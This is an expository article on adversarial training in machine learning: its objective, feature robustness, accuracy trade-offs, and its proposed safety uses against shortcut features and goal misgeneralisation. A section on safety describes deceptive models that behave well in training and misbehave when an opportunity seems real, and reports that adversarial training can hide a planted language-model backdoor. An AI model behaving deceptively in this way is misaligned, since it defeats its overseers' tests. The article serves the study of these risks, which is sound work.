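# Adversarial training as a way to shape what AI models learn, and its use for safety

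## Adversarial training and inductive bias

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model on inputs that an adversary has altered to make the model fail. The correct answers stay the same, so the model has to learn to give the right output despite the alteration. The adversary is usually a search algorithm that runs inside the training process. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers after finding that changes too small for a person to notice could make an accurate network mislabel a picture with high confidence. Inputs altered in this way are called adversarial examples. Most work on adversarial training treats it as a defence against these attacks, but it also changes which patterns in the data a model relies on.

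### Features, shortcuts and inductive bias

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes networks that appear to classify photographs of cows perfectly well but fail when the cow stands on a beach. Most cows in photographs stand on grass, and the networks had learned to detect the grass.

A feature is any function of the input that a model can use to predict the answer, so the cow's outline and the green background are both features. The outline is a core feature because it is part of the rule the designers intended. The green background is a spurious feature because it correlates with the label in the training data but is not part of that rule. Moving from pastures to beaches is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. If the test pictures also come from pastures, test accuracy cannot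 show which feature the network uses.

The training data don't determine which rule the model learns either, since both rules fit them. The choice depends on inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to choose one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. In a toy example from Geirhos and colleagues, stars and moons always appear in fixed corners of the picture. A fully connected network learns the corners instead of the shapes, but a convolutional network would not take that shortcut because it applies the same filters everywhere in the image. Besides architecture, Geirhos and colleagues list the training data, the optimisation algorithm and the loss function (the formula that scores how wrong an output is) as sources of inductive bias. Adversarial training works mainly through the loss function, by replacing the loss at each input with the highest loss in a small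 region around that input.

### The objective and one training step

Standard training looks for the weights θ that make the average loss L(θ, x, y) small over inputs x with labels y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an adversary inside that average:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over the data, δ is the alteration, and S is the perturbation set, the set of alterations the adversary may make. The inner maximization attacks the current model, and the outer minimization trains the model against that attack. If the inner loss is close to zero for every input, no alteration in S can fool the model. The objective does not guarantee robustness to alterations outside S.

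One training step on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, goes as follows in their recipe. The adversary may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The search starts from a random point within that range of the original photograph. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows for each value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and moves every value by 2 in the harmful direction. Then it projects the result back into the allowed set: any value that has strayed more than 8 from the original goes back to the limit. Seven rounds of this make up the search, which has the name projected gradient descent. In symbols, each round is

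x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇ₓL) )

where α is the step size and Π is the projection. (The loss goes up, so "descent" refers to the negative of the loss.)

Next, the training algorithm treats the altered photograph as an ordinary training example with its original label, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The next time the algorithm reaches the same photograph, it starts the search over with the updated weights.

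This procedure does not obviously lower the min-max objective, because the worst alteration changes as the weights change. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, a small enough step against the gradient at the worst input does lower it. Neural networks are not quite smooth and the search finds only an approximate maximum, so the theorem does not strictly apply. Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments instead. The loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training, and 100,000 random restarts of the search on single images ended at very similar losses, which suggests that the search comes close to the worst case.

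The quality of the search matters a good deal. A network trained against a one-step attack with the same large limit overfitted to that attack and had no robustness to projected gradient descent. Training on random changes helps even less, because their effects on the output mostly cancel out, while an adversary chooses changes that all push the output the same way. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added random noise to handwritten digits during training, and the network still misclassified 86 to 90% of adversarial examples. Adversarial training reduced the error to 17.9%, although they tested it on the same kind of attack they had used in training.

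### What ε and the norms measure

The usual perturbation set contains every change to the input of size at most ε, as measured by a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. If an adversary changes one number by 1, all three norms equal 1. If it changes a hundred numbers by 0.1 each, the ℓ∞ norm is 0.1, the ℓ2 norm is still 1 and the ℓ1 norm is 10.

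An ℓ∞ limit favours small changes to every pixel, while an ℓ1 limit favours large changes to a few. Researchers use these norms as a rough stand-in for what a person would notice in an image. The choice of norm matters because, as Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues point out in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), training against one kind of perturbation may leave a model open to another.

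### Why the objective acts as a bias

For a linear classifier the inner maximum has an exact solution. Such a classifier computes a weighted sum w·x and predicts the label, +1 or −1, from its sign. The quantity y(w·x) is the margin, which is positive when the prediction is right. Take an ℓ∞ adversary. Its best move is to shift every input value by ε against the sign of that value's weight. Each shift costs the classifier ε times the absolute size of the weight, so the total loss of margin is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, ε‖w‖₁. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, give the general form:

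worst-case margin = y(w·x) − ε‖w‖*

The last term contains the dual norm of the weights, which is the largest value of w·δ when δ has norm at most 1. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, and ℓ2 is its own dual. An ℓ1 adversary, for instance, puts its whole perturbation on the input with the largest absolute weight.

Training on the worst case thus penalises the dual norm of the weights. With an ℓ∞ adversary, the penalty resembles ℓ1 weight decay, which adds the sum of the absolute weights to the loss and tends to push small weights to zero. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that the adversarial penalty is instead applied inside the loss function and can fade once the model classifies an example with a comfortable margin, whereas weight decay continues to shrink the weights. In their digit experiments, adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, while weight decay on the first layer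 was too strong even with a coefficient a hundred times smaller.

*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) proves that adversarial training can produce a different classifier from standard training, which the existence of a penalty does not prove by itself. The proof covers logistic regression, a standard linear method, on data that a linear classifier can separate even after the perturbations. Many classifiers fit such data perfectly. Standard training by gradient descent settles on the direction with the largest ordinary margin, and adversarial training settles on the one with the largest worst-case margin, which depends on ε. The paper gives an example with two points, (½, ¼) and (½, ½), both labeled +1. The classifier with the largest ordinary margin gives the first coordinate twice the weight of the second. With an ℓ∞ adversary of size ¼, which can reduce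 the second coordinate of the first point to zero, the classifier with the largest worst-case margin ignores the second coordinate. Both classify the original points correctly, so the adversary has changed inductive bias in the strict sense, meaning training's preference among classifiers that fit the data.

The optimisation algorithm has its own inductive bias, which persists under adversarial training. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) shows that gradient descent on a linear model still favours weights with a small ℓ2 norm. When the adversary's changes are bounded in ℓ∞ norm, this bias can suit the task poorly, and the model then does worse on altered test inputs than one trained with an algorithm that favours a small ℓ1 norm.

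Deep networks have no such exact formula. The closest result in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) is an upper bound on the adversarial loss, which suggests that adversarial training favours functions whose output changes slowly as the input changes. This agrees with the linear result but is weaker evidence, and finding out which features survive in deep networks mostly requires experiments.

### A worked example with one strong feature and a hundred weak ones

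In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a simple classification task in which the effect of adversarial training on features is easy to calculate. Each example has a label y, either +1 or −1. One strong feature, also +1 or −1, matches the label 95% of the time. There are also many weak features, say a hundred, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.3y and variance 1.

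The sign of a single weak feature is right only about 62% of the time. The average of all hundred still has mean 0.3, but its standard deviation is only 0.1, so its sign is wrong only when it falls more than three standard deviations below its mean, which makes it about 99.9% accurate. Using the weak features therefore helps a standard learner, and the best possible classifier for unaltered data gives the strong feature only about as much weight as five weak ones.

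An ℓ∞ adversary that can change each feature by up to 0.6 can shift the mean of every weak feature from 0.3 in the right direction to 0.3 in the wrong one. The average of the weak features then gives the wrong label about 99.9% of the time. The strong feature moves from 1 to 0.4 at worst and keeps its sign.

The margin formula shows that training leads to the same result. Per unit of weight, a weak feature adds 0.3 to the margin on average, but an attack can subtract 0.6. The strong feature adds 0.9 on average, because it is right 95% of the time and wrong 5%, and an attack can subtract the same 0.6. Only the strong feature adds more than an attack can subtract, so the robust model uses it alone and has 95% accuracy.

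| Classifier | Unaltered inputs | ℓ∞ adversary, ε = 0.6 | ℓ2 adversary, ε = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 100 weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.2% |
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The last column follows from the same formula. An ℓ2 adversary has to divide its budget over a hundred features, so it can lower their average by only 0.06. The weak features remain the better choice against that adversary. Whether a feature is robust (still predictive after the worst allowed perturbation) therefore depends on the perturbation set as well as the data.

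Tsipras and colleagues prove a version of this for the support vector machine, a common linear classifier. Their condition is slightly stricter, requiring a hundred weak features to have a mean of at least 0.4. Standard training then gives more than 99% accuracy on unaltered inputs but less than 1% under attack, while adversarial training gives 95% in both cases. They found a similar pattern with linear classifiers on real handwritten digits, where the standard model put some weight even on weakly correlated pixels and the robust model put none on them.

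### The price in accuracy

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered inputs, and robust accuracy is accuracy on inputs that an adversary has altered. In the worked example, no classifier can score highly on both. Tsipras and colleagues prove that with an ℓ∞ adversary of size 0.6 or more, a classifier with a clean error of δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. A clean accuracy of 99% therefore caps robust accuracy at 19%, and a clean accuracy of 96% caps it at 76%. More training data would not help, because the limit comes from the data distribution.

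Adversarial training also lowers the clean accuracy of real networks. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% clean accuracy with standard training. After adversarial training, its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. Later models are much better, but the gap has not closed. The most robust CIFAR-10 model listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) has 93.6% clean and 75.3% robust accuracy. Bunzel also compared 186 robust image classifiers from 2018 to 2024 with standard models. Where a standard result existed for the same architecture, the robust models' clean accuracy was 4 to 14 percentage points lower on average, depending on the dataset and the norm.

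Training against a stronger adversary can lower clean accuracy more than it raises robust accuracy. In an experiment in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), raising ε to 10/255 partway through training lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 82% to between 78% and 79%, while robust accuracy under a standard set of attacks rose by less than half a percentage point.

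The theorem shows that the trade-off is unavoidable for some data, but researchers disagree about whether it is inherent in real data such as photographs. People recognise objects accurately and seem unaffected by these perturbations, which suggests that a model could be both accurate and robust. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also cite theoretical distributions in which robustness and accuracy rise together. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training on handwritten digits raised clean accuracy when training examples were few, but the benefit shrank and then reversed as the dataset grew.

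### Robust features and intended features

The penalty on a feature in the worked example depends on how well the feature predicts the label and how far an allowed perturbation can move it, not on whether it belongs to the intended rule. Suppose the label is "cow", the strong feature is grass, and the hundred weak features are faint cues from the animal's hide, horns and outline. The calculation is unchanged, so adversarial training makes the model discard the cues from the cow and rely on the grass. If the strong feature is instead the animal's outline and the weak ones are incidental pixel patterns, the same training brings the model closer to what its designers wanted.

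Tsipras and colleagues argue that a model that has learned to ignore tiny changes to pixels should be closer to human vision, because people ignore them too. This is a good reason to expect adversarial training to discourage reliance on features that people cannot see, but not on a green background, which anyone can see and which changing pixel values by 8 out of 255 will not remove. Too much robustness can also cause errors. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues show a picture that looks to people like something else after a change of small ℓ2 norm. A classifier that is robust to all changes of that size must give both pictures the same label, so it gets one of them wrong.

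## The safety argument for changing what a model relies on

Adversarial training makes a model stop relying on any features the adversary can reverse. Some AI safety researchers therefore hope to stop models from relying on unwanted features by letting the adversary reverse only those. Beth Barnes's *Some thoughts on why adversarial training might be useful* (2021) lists this hope as one of four reasons for using the method.

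### Four reasons for adversarial training

The model may have learned a poor heuristic, a rule based on a spurious feature. Barnes's example is an image classifier that relies on high-frequency noise, which is variation between neighbouring pixels that is too fine for people to notice. An adversary can find inputs on which the heuristic and the intended rule give different outputs, and training on those inputs pushes the model towards the intended rule.

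The model may instead be deceptive, meaning that it has a goal of its own, performs well in training because that serves the goal, and plans to misbehave when it gets an opportunity. An adversary might trick it into misbehaving with a fake opportunity, which would let the designers notice the deception and perhaps train it away.

Barnes's other two reasons concern models with acceptable goals. A model might usually behave well but misbehave on some very unlikely input, or when a hostile AI sends it a sequence of messages designed to make it switch sides. It might also be incompetent, like a driving system that fails to recognise an oncoming car.

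Only the poor heuristic is directly about which features the model relies on. A deceptive model may represent the intended rule well, and probably has to in order to pass its tests. A model that a rare input can subvert relies on the right features nearly all the time. An incompetent driving system may use the right part of the image but misinterpret it. Adversarial training could help in each of these other cases by exposing a plan or repairing a weak spot, without needing to change what the model normally relies on.

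This affects which examples are worth finding. For manipulation and incompetence, Barnes wants the adversary to look for the failures that would do the most harm. For a poor heuristic, a harmless mistake is just as useful as a disastrous one. Mistaking a dog for a cat does no damage, but if the model did so because the usual noise was missing, the corrected example is evidence against relying on the noise in any photograph. (Severity doesn't matter much for catching deception either, since a small betrayal reveals it as well as a large one.)

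The line between capability failures and alignment failures is not always clear. Barnes describes a classifier that does not count a gunshot as an injury. It may have no concept of a gunshot wound, which is a capability failure, or it may understand what the designers want but pursue something else, which is an alignment failure. It may also recognise the wound but have learned to count only injuries from swords and knives, because nearly all the injuries in its training data were of that kind. Barnes is unsure how to classify this last case, but expects such failures to become rarer as models get better at guessing what people want.

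### How an adversary can separate two rules

The classifier that counts only sword and knife wounds has learned a rule that fits its data as well as the rule its designers intended. A commenter under Barnes's post explained how an adversary could break this kind of tie. Suppose researchers have collected pictures of dogs and of other things, and their preprocessing has left a faint high-frequency artefact in the dog pictures. "Contains a dog" and "contains the artefact" then fit the data equally well, and standard training may produce a model that depends on the artefact.

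Now an adversary alters the pictures to break the artefact but leave the dog intact, and the label stays "dog". The commenter suggests the usual norm-bounded perturbations, which can scramble a faint pattern but are too small to remove a dog. A model that relies on the artefact gets the altered pictures wrong, so training moves its weights towards relying on the dog, which still gives the right answer.

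The dog rule and the artefact rule both have zero error on the original data. If altered pictures with a broken artefact make up a share p of the training data, the artefact rule gets those wrong and has an error of about p, while the dog rule still has none. Training never reaches a perfect minimum, so suppose it accepts any model with an error below some tolerance τ. Training can then still produce the artefact rule if p is smaller than τ. Ordinary data collection may turn up a few dogs without the artefact, but an adversary searches for them and can make p large.

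The argument assumes that someone can tell which changes preserve the label. Without that knowledge, training teaches the model wrong answers. The argument also assumes that the adversary can alter the unwanted feature. Small pixel changes can destroy a preprocessing artefact, for example, but they can't remove the grass behind a cow.

Another comment under the post mentions a side benefit. If adversarial training removes features that people can't perceive, the remaining features should be easier to interpret, so researchers could inspect a network to see which rule it had learned. The commenter's examples came from vision networks, and it was an open question whether language models would behave the same way.

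### When an allowed change alters the label

Adversarial training usually assumes that no change within the limit ε alters the true label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested this assumption on handwritten digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They looked for changes within the usual limits that would make people read a different digit, and found, for example, that changing 20 pixels could turn a 3 into a 5.

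They then showed altered digits to 40 people. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label for 37% of the digits altered by an algorithm and 88% of the 50 digits altered by hand.

Robust models tended to keep the original label. One of them had a proof that its accuracy would stay at 87% or more under any change of this size. The proof is correct, but it treats the original label as the right answer even after the change. The model matched people's labels on only 12% of the hand-altered digits. Ordinary networks did better than robust ones. Among digits that the algorithm had successfully altered within a limit of 0.3, an undefended network matched people's labels on 33%, and a network adversarially trained with the same limit matched them on none.

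Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to features that are too robust. For example, the number of bright pixels in an image predicts the digit 8 fairly well in this dataset, and still does so after changes of 0.4, but it isn't what defines an 8. An adversary allowed to make changes that are too large therefore pushes a model towards a different kind of shortcut.

A better measure of distance would not fully solve the problem. Suppose a distance always put two images with the same true label closer together than two images with different labels. Then one labeled example of each digit would be enough to classify every image, by choosing the nearest example, so building such a distance is as hard as solving the original task. Knowing some of the changes that preserve the label does help. Slight rotations and shifts leave a digit's label unchanged, and models trained against an adversary that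 also used them agreed with people more often. Those trained with large limits still did worse than an undefended network.

### Does adversarial training only patch symptoms?

Even with correct labels, training might remove only the weaknesses that the adversary exploits. A commenter under Zack M. Davis's essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) suspected that adversarial training is "merely patching symptoms". On this view, networks have a different inductive bias from people and give too much weight to fine patterns, and adversarial training teaches them to give less weight to certain patterns without correcting that tendency.

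If that is right, robustness should not carry over well to new kinds of attack. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a set of attacks not used in training and found that existing defences gave little protection against them. The table shows the same pattern in results by Laidlaw and colleagues, which *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)* (2024) reproduces. The spatial attack shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values.

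| Image classifier trained on | Unaltered images | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack | Spatial attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images only | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ attacks | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| ℓ2 attacks | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
| Spatial attacks | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |
| All three | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% |

Training against one norm gives some protection against the other, so these models have learned more than how to resist a single attack. But it gives very little protection against spatial attacks, and spatial training gives none against either norm. A model trained on all three attacks is weaker against each one than a model trained on that attack alone. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) finds that robustness learned at one attack size (ε) also generalises poorly to other sizes.

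However, poor transfer doesn't show that the models kept their old features. A model that had switched from noise to outlines might still fail when a spatial attack distorts the outlines. Davis's essay instead looks at what an attack has to change to fool a robust model. A strong enough attack on the robust digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues deletes part of the loop of a 9 to make it a 7 or a 4.

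Davis's main example is an experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, who trained image classifiers against ℓ2 perturbations of size 1, 3 or 10 and then attacked them with perturbations of up to 30. Two photographs in their dataset typically differ by about 130. The attacks also changed what people saw, at least when they viewed a picture for 0.8 seconds or less, but random changes of the same size did not. It is hard to see why attacks on these models would also fool people if the models had only stopped using a few patterns.

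Davis quotes an older disagreement that the experiment bears on. In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, predicted that networks trained by gradient descent would always contain "weird squiggles", places where the learned function departs from the intended one on inputs that look ordinary, and that more computing power would not remove them. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that adversarial training would probably work given a large enough model and enough data. Davis takes the experiment as a clue in favour of Christiano's view but does not consider the matter settled.

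More recent measurements offer something to both sides. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, investigated how wide a range of images a network accepts as, say, a cat. They started from random noise and adjusted it until the network was more than 90% confident that it showed a cat. After collecting many such images, they estimated how many independent directions the images varied in, using the formula

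d = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is the variance along one direction. If the variance is spread evenly over k directions, d equals k.

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. By this measure, real photographs of one class vary in about 10 directions, but the images that a standard network assigns to one class vary in about 3,060. The images it classifies as cats fill almost the whole space, so there is one very close to any picture of a dog. For the most robust networks, the figure is about 250. That is a large change in what the network counts as a cat, and it seems to be more than a patch. But 250 is still far from 10, and most of the images these networks accept still look like noise. In one network with 71% robust accuracy, the accepted images for horse, dog and deer were recognisable, and these classes had some of the lowest values of d.

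Salvatore and colleagues also examined a network with 43% robust accuracy. Depending on the class, its images varied in about 1,400 to 3,000 directions, and none were recognisable. A network can therefore become much harder to attack while still assigning to a class a very wide range of images that no person would put there. The comparison covers 18 networks that differ in many ways, so it can't show how much of the change is due to adversarial training alone.

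Suppressing bad behaviour without changing its cause would be most dangerous in a deceptive model. Suppose the designers stage opportunities to misbehave and penalise the model whenever it takes one. The model could learn never to misbehave, or to misbehave only when the opportunity is real. Adversarial training can distinguish between the two only if the staged opportunities are realistic enough to fool the model. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that adversarial training can conceal a behaviour planted in a language model instead of removing it.

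### Labels for unrestricted inputs

Davis was concerned with judging whether an AI system's proposed action is good, which is a harder task than recognising animals. Suppose a learned function makes this judgement correctly on nearly all natural inputs. If the system searches an enormous number of possible actions for the one with the highest score, it may find an unnatural one that the function wrongly approves. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, argues that most alignment schemes have this weakness, because they rely on helper models to train or check the main one.

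The commenter who said adversarial training patches symptoms also doubted that it could be applied here. The designers would have to specify what the adversary may do, and a powerful search might do anything. They would also need the correct answer for every input the adversary produced, and most of those inputs would be far from any labeled example. Asking people for the answers is slow and expensive, and people may be misled by adversarial examples too. Gaziv and colleagues found small changes to pictures that mislead human judges, which counts against the method.

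This is a serious objection to using adversarial training to build a judge with no exploitable errors. Changing which feature a model relies on requires less, because the labeled examples only need to separate the unwanted feature from the intended one. People may be able to supply enough of these examples, as they did in an experiment with a classifier for injuries in text. How the model treats inputs unlike any of the examples still depends on its inductive bias.

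Labels are much less of a problem in a simulator with a known goal, because the program can compute the correct reward in any situation it generates.

### Training environments chosen by an adversary

The closest test of the argument on agents' goals uses simulated mazes. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. In one task, a mouse is rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese that is nearly always in the top-left corner of the maze, so going to the corner earns almost as much reward in training as going to the cheese. The adversary here chooses whole mazes instead of altering pixels.

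Let α be the share of training mazes in which the two goals require different behaviour, which here are mostly mazes where the cheese is not in the corner. Standard training maximises the average reward. If the reward in each maze lies between 0 and 1, an agent that always heads for the corner has an average reward at most α below the best possible. Training that stops within τ of the best possible average can therefore produce such an agent whenever α is no larger than τ. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and whether it does depends on inductive bias.

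The alternative objective uses regret, the gap between the best achievable reward in a maze and the reward the agent gets:

regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Here θ is the maze, π is the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), and V is the expected reward, with later rewards counting for less. An adversary looks for the mazes with the highest regret, and training minimises that worst-case regret. The lowest possible value is zero, because an agent that sees the whole maze could in principle play every maze perfectly. If training comes within τ of this minimum, the agent's average regret is at most τ under any distribution of mazes, however rare the informative ones were at first.

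It matters that the adversary maximises regret rather than simply minimising reward. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues used an adversary that minimised reward, in most runs about 80% of the mazes it kept were unsolvable, typically because walls cut off the cheese. An agent can learn nothing from a maze that no policy can solve, and the agents trained this way did badly even in ordinary mazes. An unsolvable maze has zero regret, so an adversary that maximises regret is not rewarded for choosing it.

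The experiments varied α from 0.001% to 10%. The baseline, domain randomisation, draws new mazes from a fixed distribution throughout training. The regret-based methods store mazes with high estimated regret and train on them. A more advanced version, ACCEL, also makes small edits to stored mazes, but in the main experiments these edits could not move the cheese. The adversary received no information about which mazes separated the two goals.

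With domain randomisation, agents headed for the corner until about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. With every regret-based method, agents went for the cheese when only 1% did. In a second task, the cheese normally lies on a dish, and the unintended goal is to reach the dish. Domain randomisation worked there when at least 1% of the mazes had the cheese off the dish. At 0.1% it began to work after much longer training, but at lower shares 1.5 billion steps did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. ACCEL with an exact calculation of the best possible reward was robust in every task at every share above zero, including one maze in 100,000.

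The dish task also directly tested the effect of inductive bias. The agent's input normally encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once, which makes the dish easier to learn. When each was encoded once, all the methods were fairly robust. Extra copies of the dish's position made domain randomisation much more likely to produce dish-seeking agents, while the regret-based methods performed about as well as before. This is good evidence that an adversary can overcome a bias towards the wrong goal when it has suitable mazes.

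Abdel Sadek and colleagues' method depends on the same two assumptions as the argument about dogs and artefacts: that designers can train in the informative mazes once they have found them, and that the reward in those mazes is correct. When no training maze separated the goals and the edits could not create one, the adversary had nothing to amplify and the agents misgeneralised. ACCEL prevented misgeneralisation even with α at zero when it could move the cheese freely.

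The test mazes came from the same generator as the rare informative mazes in training, so the main results provide little evidence about mazes the adversary could not supply. Another experiment placed the cheese only in a region around the corner during training and anywhere in the maze during testing. Some agents trained with regret-based methods still found it, while those trained with domain randomisation did poorly whatever the size of the region. Some agents had also learned the goal incompletely, and failed to collect the cheese from certain positions when the researchers moved it around an otherwise fixed maze.

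The method can also fail because the adversary has to estimate regret. In a third task, the mouse uses keys to open chests and gets a reward only for the chests. Keys are scarce in most training mazes, so an agent may learn to hoard them, which wastes time in mazes with many keys and few chests. When regret isn't computed exactly, the adversary uses the best reward seen so far in a maze as its estimate of the best possible one. Agents rarely do well by chance in mazes with few chests, so this estimate is too low there, and the adversary fails to select the mazes most useful for correcting the hoarding. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation.

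*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) found more generally that current regret estimates miss challenging environments, and proposed one that identifies them better. Other researchers are widening the choice of environments. In *COvolve* (2026), language models write both the environments and the agents' policies. This could let the adversary target more unwanted features, but each new environment also needs a correct reward.

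Another way to estimate the best possible reward is to train a second agent and measure its reward. An early system called PAIRED did this, using an adversary to look for environments where the second agent did much better than the first. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a case where the adversary appeared to tell the two agents apart, applying stronger forces to the first and making the task easier for the second. This made the estimated regret high even though the adversary had not found a real weakness in the first agent.

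## Separating robust from non-robust features in CIFAR-10

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) studied which features image classifiers use. Because nobody can list the features of a photograph and remove them one at a time, the researchers used trained networks to build altered versions of CIFAR-10 in which only some features still predicted the label. They then trained new networks on the altered images and tested these networks on the ordinary test set.

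Ilyas and colleagues wanted to know why adversarial examples exist. They argue that these examples can exploit features that people can't see but that predict the label in new photographs. Standard training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favour a cat's ears over an invisible pattern that works equally well. A common view had been that adversarial examples were bugs, caused by overfitting or by the geometry of inputs with thousands of dimensions, and that better training would remove them.

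### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The formal definitions cover problems with two classes, where the label y is +1 or −1. A feature f gives each input a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. It is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

This means f tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. A feature that always equals the label has a usefulness of 1, and one unrelated to the label has a usefulness of 0.

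A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if

E[ min over δ in S of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A feature f is robust if it still points to the right class on average after an adversary alters each input to push f as far as possible towards the wrong class.

A useful non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ well above zero but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. It helps classify unaltered inputs, but an adversary can make it point to the wrong class on average. The hundred weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' example are useful non-robust features.

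Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, works out the linear case. If f(x) is a weighted sum a·x divided by its standard deviation s, then

worst-case usefulness = E[ y · f(x) ] − ε‖a‖* / s

The penalty contains the same dual norm of the weights as the margin formula for linear classifiers.

Goh also found a flaw in the definition of useful non-robust features. Suppose r is a robust feature with a usefulness of 0.9, and n an unrelated, useless feature that an adversary can shift by 2. The mixture 0.8r + 0.6n has a usefulness of 0.72, and shifting n alone lowers this to −0.48. The mixture therefore counts as a useful non-robust feature, although all its usefulness comes from r. Nakkiran (2019) goes further in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calling the definition vacuous because every data distribution has non-robust features under it. Ilyas and colleagues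 concede that the definition allows mixtures like Goh's, but argue that their experiments rule them out.

They also work out what adversarial training does to non-robust features in a simple case. The two classes are normal distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the standard classifier gives each one a weight equal to its mean divided by its variance. Training against a weak ℓ2 adversary leaves the means alone but replaces Σ with approximately

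Σᵣ = ½Σ + I/λ + √(Σ/λ + ¼Σ²)

where I is the identity matrix and λ gets smaller as ε grows. Suppose one input has mean ±1 and standard deviation 1, and another has mean ±0.2 and standard deviation 0.1. The second input is the better predictor, right 98% of the time against 84%, but a change of 0.4 is enough to swap its two class means. Standard training gives the inputs weights of 1 and 20. With λ = 10, adversarial training gives them weights of about 0.84 and 1.5. Ilyas and colleagues describe this as a prior over features, with a strength that depends on ε.

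### A dataset built from a robust network's features

The main experiments start with a network adversarially trained against changes to the image with ℓ2 size up to 0.5. The layer just before the output produces a list of numbers for each image, called its representation, and the network's answer is a linear function of those numbers. Ilyas and colleagues treat these numbers as the features the network uses.

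To make one training example, they took a target image, say a frog, and a random starting image, say a truck. Gradient descent then adjusted the truck's pixels for 1,000 steps to make the network represent it like the frog:

min over x′ of ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖₂

where x is the frog, g(x) is its representation, and x′ starts as the truck. The finished image gets the label "frog". The features that the robust network uses now roughly match the frog's. Any other features should still be the truck's, and these don't predict the label because the choice of truck was random. This is an assumption, since adjusting the pixels to change some features could change others too.

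Ilyas and colleagues did this for every training image to produce the robust dataset. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network to produce the non-robust dataset, where the image still looks mostly like the truck but is labeled "frog". They also made versions of both datasets starting from random noise. They then trained new networks on each dataset using standard training, with no adversary.

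| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 attack, ε = 0.25 | ℓ2 attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, robust dataset | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, robust dataset started from noise | 84.1% | 48.3% | 29.4% |
| Standard, non-robust dataset | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Standard, non-robust dataset started from noise | 45.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |

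Changing only the images raised accuracy under the weaker attack from about 4% to 48%. The fragility of standard networks therefore depends on the data as well as the training method. The control shows that rewriting the images does not create robustness by itself. Networks with other architectures gave the same results, so the datasets do not simply encode the weights of the network used to make them.

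The new network was still much less robust than the adversarially trained one. Part of the gap comes from differences between rewritten and ordinary images. When the rewriting started from noise, accuracy under the weaker attack was 77% on the rewritten images used for training, 62% on rewritten test images and 48% on ordinary test images.

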